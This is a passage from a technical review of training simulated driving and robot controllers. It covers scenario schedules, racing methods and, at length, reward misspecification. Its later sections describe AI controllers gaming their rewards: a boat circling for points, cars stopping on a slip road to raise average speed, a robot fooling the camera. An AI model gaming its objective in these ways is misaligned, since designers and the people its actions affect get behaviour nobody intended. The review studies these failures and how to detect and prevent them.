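| Two patterns | 2,380 | 1,452 | – | 1,916 |
| Three patterns | 1,970 | 2,123 | 1,467 | 1,853 |

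The car kept its earlier skills because the old patterns still counted towards its score. It handled three patterns about as well on average as it had first handled one. But Eraqi and colleagues report no result for this car on the fourth pattern, which would have shown whether it could cope with new traffic. They also did not compare it with a car trained on all three patterns from the start, so the benefit could come from the variety of patterns rather than from adding them gradually.

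### The order of the scenarios

Two studies of walking robots examine the order of the scenarios separately from their variety. Their scenarios differ in the robot's body, such as its leg length, rather than its surroundings. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2024) tested every candidate on one body per generation, then ran only the best candidate on all the bodies. For a two-legged walker with 64 bodies, this took about 87 runs per generation, compared with about 1,470 for running every candidate on every body. This schedule produced better controllers with about 170,000 runs than testing on every body did with 290,000. They used xNES, which also performed well with constant replacement in the balancing task.

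Evolving a four-legged robot on 64 bodies instead of only the standard one lowered its score on the standard body from 1,482 to 562, but raised its score on a range of similar bodies from 588 to 1,998.

A gradual order, in which each body closely resembled the one before, worked best. Random order did worse, and large jumps between bodies did worst. *The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization* (Barba, Yaman and Iacca, 2024) compared gradual and random order again on two tasks. It found a significant difference only on the training bodies of one task, and none on unfamiliar bodies. The gradual order returned to the smallest body whenever it reached the largest, so neither study shows that scenarios should become steadily harder.

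Barba and colleagues also tested a program that more often selected the bodies that had recently improved the controller's validation score. This performed significantly better than random choice on unfamiliar bodies in one of three tasks. Choosing mostly extreme bodies gave the best results on bodies outside the training range but the worst within it, so it suits a designer who expects conditions more extreme than the simulator can represent.

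When progress stalls, Triebold and Yaman's program removes the bodies that the current controller handles worst and later evolves a separate controller for them. Removing driving scenarios in this way would be risky, because they could be the dangerous ones and the vehicle would have to select the right controller in time.

### Extra runs for close contests

The schedules so far mostly give every candidate the same number of scenarios, although some candidates are obviously bad after a few runs. *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* explains the difficulty: too many runs slow learning, while too few make the ranking unreliable. Racing methods adjust the number for each candidate. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, added one to CMA-ES and report that it made learning faster and more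 robust. A simple race works like this:

1. The program runs each remaining candidate in one more scenario.
2. It calculates a range that probably contains each candidate's true average score.
3. If a candidate's range lies wholly below those of enough others, it drops out. If its range lies wholly above enough others, it is sure of selection and needs no more runs.
4. The race ends when the program has filled all the places or used up its allowance of runs.

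A Hoeffding race uses the widest possible spread of scores, W, to calculate a range around the measured average. After n runs, the true average lies within W × √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5%, this margin is about 1.36 × W/√n.

Suppose that a collision costs the delivery vehicle 100 points and is the only source of variation, so W = 100. The novice's true score is −48 and the careful vehicle's is 7.5. Their ranges typically separate after about 24 runs each, so the program wastes little time on the novice. Separating the careful vehicle from the fast one, which scores 5, takes about 12,000 runs. A Bernstein race also uses the measured variance, which lowers this to about 2,700. (Both figures would be somewhat higher with a correction for checking the ranges after every round.)

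Racing therefore saves runs on candidates that crash often, but detecting rare collisions still takes many runs. A race between two fairly safe vehicles could use up most of the budget unless the program limits its length. The program should also test every candidate in the same scenarios in the same order, so that it does not eliminate a candidate merely for facing a hard scenario early.

### Scenarios in reinforcement learning

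Reinforcement learning doesn't need to score a population in each generation, so a program can draw a different scenario for almost every episode. The main question is how many different scenarios it needs. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes a controller that learned by driving all the cars in each simulation, with between 10 and 50,000 training scenarios. When tested among copies of itself, the controller caused a collision in 14% of tests after training on 10 scenarios, and in 0.5% to 1% after training on 50,000. Among recorded human traffic, its collision rate fell from 25.2% to 2%. The reward function was the same throughout, so these improvements came from adding scenarios and did not require a larger collision penalty.

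*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* reports a similar test with 100 to 100,000 training scenarios. With 10,000 or more, the controller did about as well on new scenarios as on those it had trained on. The controller trained on 10,000 still had a collision in 0.44% of new scenarios.

These numbers are very different from the 25 to 50 scenarios that worked well in the balancing studies because those studies' figures count only the scenarios in use at one time. A program that replaces 25 scenarios every 100 generations for 20,000 generations uses 5,000 different scenarios in total. Both families can therefore learn from thousands of scenarios, although the evolutionary method has to use them in small batches.

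A curriculum sets which scenarios a controller trains on next. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025), a program adjusted the number of other road users as a car learned to cross intersections without signals. The car had fewer collisions and drove faster than one trained on random scenarios. A car trained on fixed scenarios kept closest to the target speed but had more collisions. Unlike the incremental experiment by Eraqi and colleagues, this one compares a curriculum with random scenarios, so it gives better evidence that the choice of scenarios matters.

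Training only on dangerous scenarios has drawbacks. *RAD-2* (2026) compared driving controllers trained on scenarios chosen for safety, for efficient progress, or for a mixture of both. Training on safety scenarios alone reduced efficiency, training on efficiency scenarios alone reduced safety, and the mixture gave the best balance. Gran Turismo Sophy's developers saw a stronger version of the first problem when cars trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from all other cars.

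*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) reports that a planner trained on generated collision scenarios handled these scenarios much better and drove as well as before in ordinary traffic. However, the planner learned by imitating examples and another model, not from rewards, so no collision penalty could have made it overly cautious.

*Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) uses evolution to choose the mixture of training scenarios. In one illustration, three copies of the same starting controller trained on different mixtures and then faced the same test. The copy trained with the densest traffic and smallest safety margins accepted a narrow gap and hit another car. The copy trained with the lightest traffic avoided the other car but swerved off the road. The third slowed early and finished safely. These single cases show that harder training scenarios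 can still leave a controller unsafe, but the paper warns that they don't show which feature of the scenarios made the difference.

### A schedule to start from

The steps below are for an evolutionary method. No study has tested them all together, so each one ends with the evidence for it.

1. Before training, divide the scenarios into a training pool, a validation set and a final test set. Put some conditions in the test set that the training pool lacks, such as a different street layout. *Supported: the ball-collecting robot's score fell by about two-thirds on new scenarios.*
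2. Begin with one or two kinds of traffic, and add another when the best candidate does well on each kind so far. Keep the old kinds in the score. *Weakly supported: Eraqi and colleagues' car kept its skills, but they had no comparison without the gradual start.*
3. Run every candidate in a generation in the same 25 to 50 scenarios. *The number has support from the balancing tasks only. The case for sharing scenarios is mainly statistical.*
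4. Replace the scenarios every 10 to 100 generations, or in every generation with xNES or sNES, and re-run any surviving parents. *Supported on the balancing tasks, but untested for rare collisions.*
5. Include at least one scenario of each known danger in every set, with a lower weight to correct for the extra danger. *Untested in this form, although the mixed training in RAD-2 points the same way.*
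6. Give extra scenarios to candidates whose scores are too close to rank, up to a fixed limit. *Supported for CMA-ES in general, but not for rare collisions.*
7. Run the best candidate of each generation on the validation set, and keep the one that does best there. *Supported: Pagliuca and Nolfi often found the best controller before the end of a run.*
8. Run the chosen controller once on the final test set, and report its task reward and collision rate separately. The rule of three gives the number of runs needed. If the controller fails and goes back for more training, use a new test set next time, because the old one has now influenced the design. *This step follows from statistics and needs no experiment.*

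In reinforcement learning, a large and varied training pool replaces steps 3, 4 and 6. The self-play results suggest using at least 10,000 scenarios for driving. The validation set and the final test set are just as necessary, because a designer who keeps the best of several training runs is also making a selection.

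## Controllers that score well and behave badly

A final test can show that a controller behaves badly but not why. The score may be wrong, the training program may have failed to maximise it, or the test may include conditions that training left out. Each cause needs a different fix, and increasing the accident penalty may not fix any of them.

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward and what the designer wants. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the controller a program finds for it doesn't meet the user's expectations. It attributes the mismatch partly to people's wrong beliefs about the machine and partly to their limited ability to work out what a reward will lead to. But poor training can also produce a controller that disappoints its designer, so the designer needs a way to tell whether the reward or the training is at fault.

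### Finding the cause

One test is to compare the bad behaviour with a minimally corrected version of it:

1. Record the runs in which the controller behaves badly.
2. Run the same scenarios again with the smallest change that removes the fault, such as braking a second earlier.
3. Calculate both returns using the reward function, discount factor and ending rules from training.
4. Average over enough scenarios to include rare accidents.

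If the bad behaviour has a higher return than the corrected version, the score is wrong, and more training would only reinforce the behaviour. If it has a lower return, the score is right on this point and the program failed to find the better behaviour. If the fault appears only in conditions that were absent from training, the controller needs training on more varied scenarios.

The examples below are invented. The delivery vehicle loses 100 points for a collision and 0.01 for each second, and the correction doesn't change the number of parcels it delivers.

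| Bad behaviour | Minimal correction | Effect on the score | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives along the pavement to pass a queue | Waits 20 seconds in the queue | −0.2 | Misspecified score |
| Brakes late in training and collides in 5% of runs | Brakes earlier, takes 10 seconds longer and collides in 1% | +3.9 | Weak optimisation |
| Drives well in training but collides in 20% of runs on ice | Slows down on ice, takes 60 seconds longer and collides in 2% | +17.4 | New conditions |

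Testing in new conditions can also reveal a fault in the scoring function. A vehicle trained on streets without pavements would start driving on pavements only in the test, but keeping it off them would still lower its score. Adding streets with pavements to the training set would therefore teach it to drive on them more often.

A clumsy correction can make the test wrongly indicate a flaw in the score. A vehicle that brakes too hard, for example, may lose points for reasons unrelated to the fault, so several corrections are worth trying. A good result also shows only that the score does not reward that one fault. Some third behaviour, such as staying parked, may score higher than both versions.

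OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a clear case of misspecification. OpenAI trained a controller to play CoastRunners, a racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. Completing the course normally would have scored less, so the training had succeeded at raising the score.

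Evolution exploits scores in the same way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers and includes a category for misspecified fitness functions. In a case from 2002, researchers tried to evolve an electronic circuit with its own oscillator, but the circuit instead picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers. The fitness function didn't test the circuit away from those computers, where it would presumably have stopped working.

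### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is to leave a harm out of the reward function. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions a simulated game of hide-and-seek by Baker and colleagues. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

A score can also penalise the right harms but give them the wrong weights. The CARLA reward described earlier, for example, includes only a tiny penalty for wrecking the car.

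Other scores use an imperfect proxy for safety. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* lists two that researchers have used in CARLA. Time headway is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the car's own speed, and time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car follows 5 metres behind another and both travel at 20 metres per second, the gap is not closing, so time to collision is infinite and the car incurs no penalty for tailgating. Its headway is only a quarter of a second, so a headway penalty can cover this case. But headway ignores the speed of the vehicle in front. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has a headway of 2 seconds whether it is 40 metres behind a car moving at the same speed or 40 metres from a stationary lorry, although it only has to brake for the lorry.

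Finally, the program may fail to detect the unsafe event. Eraqi and colleagues' rule for assigning blame could find neither vehicle responsible for a head-on collision, so neither would receive a penalty. The program may also register a success that didn't happen. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It moved between the object and the camera in a way that the learned reward wrongly counted as success.

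A larger penalty corrects a weight that was set too low, but it does nothing about a harm the reward function leaves out, because there is no term to enlarge. When detection is faulty, the effect of a larger penalty depends on which accidents the detector misses. If it misses half of all collisions at random, a penalty of 100 works like one of 50, and doubling it makes up for the missed collisions. If the vehicle has a contact sensor only on its front bumper, doubling the penalty makes reversing into things more attractive than hitting them head-on.

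### When better controllers did worse

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested what happens when increasingly capable controllers are trained on misspecified rewards. They wrote nine proxy rewards (scores that stand in for what the designer wants) for four simulated tasks, trained controllers on each proxy and measured the true reward separately. Some proxies had the wrong weights, some used a different measure for the same idea, and one measured the right thing over too small an area.

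| Task | Proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Covid restrictions | Too small a weight on health | No | – |
| | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
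| Riverraid, an Atari game | Too small a weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

These results come mainly from varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks generally received more proxy reward, but in five of the nine cases they received less true reward. In four of those five, the controller's behaviour changed suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

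The clearest change came in a task where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway went faster. This raised the average speed, but the average commute got longer because the cars on the slip road weren't moving.

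Other kinds of capability could also do harm. In traffic, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward without changing the proxy much. In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table shows no fall for that proxy.

Whether the glucose result counts as bad behaviour depends on whose preferences define the true objective. The controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, and the proxy measures the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Larger networks reduced that risk but used more insulin. Many people would prefer the healthier patient, but Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who can't afford the extra insulin. They price insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so a treatment pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit for every 4,200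 or so extra units. The larger network's treatment prevented fewer than that.

None of the nine proxies concerns collisions, so the study supports a general warning more than a prediction about crash penalties. A designer who tests a reward on a small network can't assume it will work on a large one, even if the results have improved steadily so far.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad controllers without using the true reward. They compared each controller's actions with those of a smaller controller that people had checked. Each of the three detectors they report did well on some tasks and poorly on others. One picked out the worse of two Covid controllers 88% of the time, but its rate was only 57% on one of the traffic tasks, where guessing would give 50%. These percentages are rough because the tests covered only 10 to 23 controllers per task.

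### When a simplified score is safe to maximise

A designer might hope to avoid these problems with a score that is simpler than the truth but never contradicts it. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such a score exists. They call two rewards hackable if there is any pair of controllers, A and B, for which

**true score of A < true score of B, but proxy score of A > proxy score of B**

A proxy reward is unhackable if no controller scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. An unhackable proxy can still give the same score to two controllers with different true rewards, so it may not be sufficient to identify the better one.

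They illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable, although the robot may leave the kitchen dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, a proxy can omit rooms without becoming hackable as long as the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room that remains.

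The delivery vehicles show how quickly this breaks down. Suppose that the right penalty for a collision is 100 points, but the designer uses 150 or 200. The third row is a controller that picks at random before each run between driving carefully and staying parked:

| Controller | True score (C = 100) | Proxy with C = 150 | Proxy with C = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7.5 | 7.25 | 7 |
| Fast | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
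| Careful or parked, at random | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.5 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Novice | −48 | −73 | −98 |

Both proxies rank the random controller above the fast vehicle, which reverses their true order. Without that third row, neither proxy reverses any pair. At 200, the fast and parked vehicles tie, which Skalse and colleagues call a simplification because the proxy scores two controllers equally without reversing any pair. They prove that any finite list of controllers has some useful unhackable proxy, as long as at least two of the controllers behave differently.

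If controllers may act at random, this happens to every proxy that doesn't already rank all controllers exactly as the true reward does. (A proxy that gives every controller the same score is the one exception, and it is useless.) The proof is short for controllers that choose a behaviour before each run:

1. Take the controller that both rewards rank best and the one that both rank worst.
2. For any third controller, find the mixture of best and worst that ties with it on the true reward, and the mixture that ties with it on the proxy.
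3. If these mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third controller on one reward and loses to it on the other, so the rewards are hackable.
4. If they never differ, every controller has the same place between worst and best on both rewards, so the rankings are identical.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to controllers that choose at random at each step. It still holds even among only those controllers that come close to the highest proxy score, or only those that rarely act at random.

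A simplified collision score will therefore always misrank some pair of controllers, but this may not matter. The careful vehicle still ranks first under both proxies in the table, so successful training would find it. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackable rewards often cause no trouble. They advise limiting either the set of possible controllers or the amount of optimisation, and validating a controller before using it.

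### Proxies that stop tracking the truth

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser standard, defined relative to an existing controller called the base policy. A score counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a controller trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

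Average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow by this standard, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, but training pushes the controller into doing so, and higher average speeds then no longer go with shorter commutes.

Their remedy is to penalise the controller for spending its time in situations that were rare for the base controller. They measure the difference with a quantity called the chi-squared divergence:

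χ² = sum over all situations of (new share of time − old share)² / old share

If a controller raises its time in one situation from 50% to 60%, at the expense of all others, χ² is 0.04. If it raises it from 0.1% to 50%, χ² is about 249. Write r for the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base controller. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

**gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r**

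Both gains are relative to the base controller, in standard deviations of its rewards. With r = 0.8, the controller in the mild case is certain to be an improvement if its proxy reward rises by more than 0.12 standard deviations. In the extreme case, the same guarantee requires a rise of more than about 9.5 standard deviations.

A common alternative is to keep the new controller's actions close to the base controller's in each situation. Small differences in action can add up, however. In the glucose task, slightly less insulin at each dose eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. (Laidlaw and colleagues reverse the roles used by Pan and colleagues, so that health is the true reward and the proxy favours saving money on insulin.)

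They compared the two approaches on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks, and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. That robot can cheat by standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the plants look watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Covid restrictions | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
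| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, with similar actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, with similar situations | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy reward alone gave very bad results in every task. Penalising unfamiliar situations achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base controller in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the Covid task.

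These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. A designer without the true reward couldn't do that. The formula gives the right strength if the correlation r is known, but rare accidents make r hard to estimate. Suppose the proxy ignores collisions entirely and has a standard deviation of 1, and collisions cost 100 points and occur once in 100,000 steps. The correlation is still about 0.95. A sample of 10,000 steps has a 90% chance of containing no collision, in which case the proxy looks perfect and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

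The method also depends on a good base controller. It discourages a vehicle from doing worse than before, but doing no worse is still unsafe if the original vehicle collided in one run out of 20. It also rules out any improvement that requires entering situations the base controller never met.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work by training the controller against the worst possible true reward that has an assumed correlation with the proxy. The designer still has to supply that correlation. The paper reports better worst-case results in five environments.

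### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from the observation that designers write a reward with particular scenarios in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in the light of those scenarios. The program considers many possible true rewards and applies Bayes' rule:

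**P(true reward, given the written one) ∝ P(writing it, given the true reward) × P(true reward)**

"Inverse Reward Design" assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Suppose a delivery vehicle trained only on dry streets, and its reward has a weight of zero for ice. That weight had no effect in training, so the designer could have thought ice was harmless or terrible. The right penalty for ice therefore remains uncertain. If the penalty for crossing an icy street might be zero or 50 points, a cautious vehicle takes a 60-second detour, which has a penalty of 0.6. If the training streets had included ice, a weight of zero would have been good evidence that the designer didn't mind it.

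Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this approach can reduce side effects and reward hacking. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that the program can ask the designer about the situations where it is most uncertain.

The method can account for uncertainty only about features chosen in advance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, so if "ice" isn't one of them, the vehicle treats an icy street like any other. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the training scenarios, so it doesn't help with a collision penalty that was too small from the start. If the reward is uncertain across most of a new city, the vehicle may stay parked.

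### Learning a reward from human comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to write a formula that scores them. A program can show them pairs of recorded runs and train a network to give higher scores to the runs they prefer. The controller then maximises the network's score.

That score is also a proxy, and controllers have exploited it. Pan and colleagues cite a controller trained with a learned reward to play the video game Pong, which kept hitting the ball back and forth without trying to win the point.

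*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as a mixture of true acceptability, q, and some irrelevant feature, s, that people happened to favour in the comparisons:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

For a vehicle, s might be smoothness. With α = 0.7, a safe but jerky run with q = 0.9 and s = 0.2 scores 0.69, while a smooth run that passes too close to a cyclist, with q = 0.6 and s = 1, scores 0.72. The score may be accurate for most ordinary runs, but training pushes the controller towards runs whose scores are too high.

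Rare accidents are a further difficulty, because people would see only about ten collisions in 1,000 comparisons between runs of the careful vehicle. A designer already knows that collisions are bad and can write a penalty for them into the reward function.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a handwritten reward and uses comparisons to correct it. On Pan and colleagues' tasks, this did substantially better than learning the whole reward from comparisons. It also seems more promising for safety, because the collision penalty doesn't have to be learned from a handful of examples.

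### Keeping a safety measure out of training

A designer can also measure safety separately and never train on the result. The basic reason, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), is that a high task reward doesn't guarantee safe actions.

A success measure has to be hard to satisfy by doing nothing. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), a study of motorway driving, defines success as finishing an episode without a collision, so a car that stayed still would succeed whenever nothing hit it. The study therefore also reports a speed score, which is zero if the car averages 20 metres per second or less. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) counts a run as successful only if the robots reach their destination without colliding.

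The test also needs to detect accidents independently of the reward. If both rely on the same front bumper sensor, neither penalises a vehicle for reversing into walls.

A held-out measure loses its independence if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the measure improves, because the designer is then optimising the measure by hand. Knox and colleagues recommend using observed behaviour only to improve how the reward measures outcomes, or to tune a separate shaping term. For example, if a test shows that the vehicle drives on pavements, the designer can add the missing harm to the reward, but shouldn't try random weights until the vehicle stops doing it.

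### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write reward functions as code. *AED* (2025) describes Eureka, a well-known system that, like AutoReward, revises its reward functions after training. Eureka's language model starts from the simulator's source code, and Eureka rates each trained controller using a simple measure of success written by a person.

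Designers express what they want mainly through that simple measure, so they can misspecify it there too. If one candidate reward produces the fast delivery vehicle and another the careful one, a system that selects by parcels delivered will keep the reward that produced the fast vehicle, even though that vehicle has ten times as many collisions.

*RF-Agent* (2026) reports that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on nearly all of its walking and manipulation tasks, even with a small language model. But this is a comparison of task performance, and a robot hand can hit the frame while successfully opening a door.

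Results also vary widely. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) drops the handwritten measure of success and uses the language model to generate that as well as the reward function. It finds that the average candidate fails and that designers need many runs to find a good one. The best of many runs, like the best of 400 evolved controllers, tends to be a lucky one, so choosing it makes an independent safety test more important.

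The study of robots in formation warns against judging candidate reward functions by the size of the reward they produce. The language model that writes them can raise that number by scaling up the coefficients or by rewarding actions that contribute nothing to the task. The study therefore used separate measures, including collision-free arrival and total time.

Direct evidence on safety is scarcer and less encouraging. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained simulated cars on two rewards written by language models and reports collision rates of 0.767 and 0.930. It concludes that such rewards can't reliably produce safe driving in mixed traffic. But one of the expert-written rewards it tested had a collision rate of 0.817, so the problem may not be that language models wrote the rewards. The cars trained on the language models' rewards were also moving at only about 0.5 km/h when they collided, so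 those collisions could be gentle bumps or other vehicles hitting a nearly stopped car. The study also proposes a competing method, so a comparison by an independent group would carry more weight.

A language model can also score behaviour directly, without writing a formula. *Towards Precise Intent-Aligned VLA Aerial Navigation via Expert-Guided GRPO* (2026) uses one to rate complete drone flights on how well they followed an instruction, including their safety and style. Certified pilots independently assessed 10,000 flights from training, and the model's scores usually fell within a set tolerance of theirs. Testing on these flights was sensible, because training is when a controller would learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. But if 1% of the flights were dangerous, the model could misjudge every one of them and still agree with the pilots 99% of the time.
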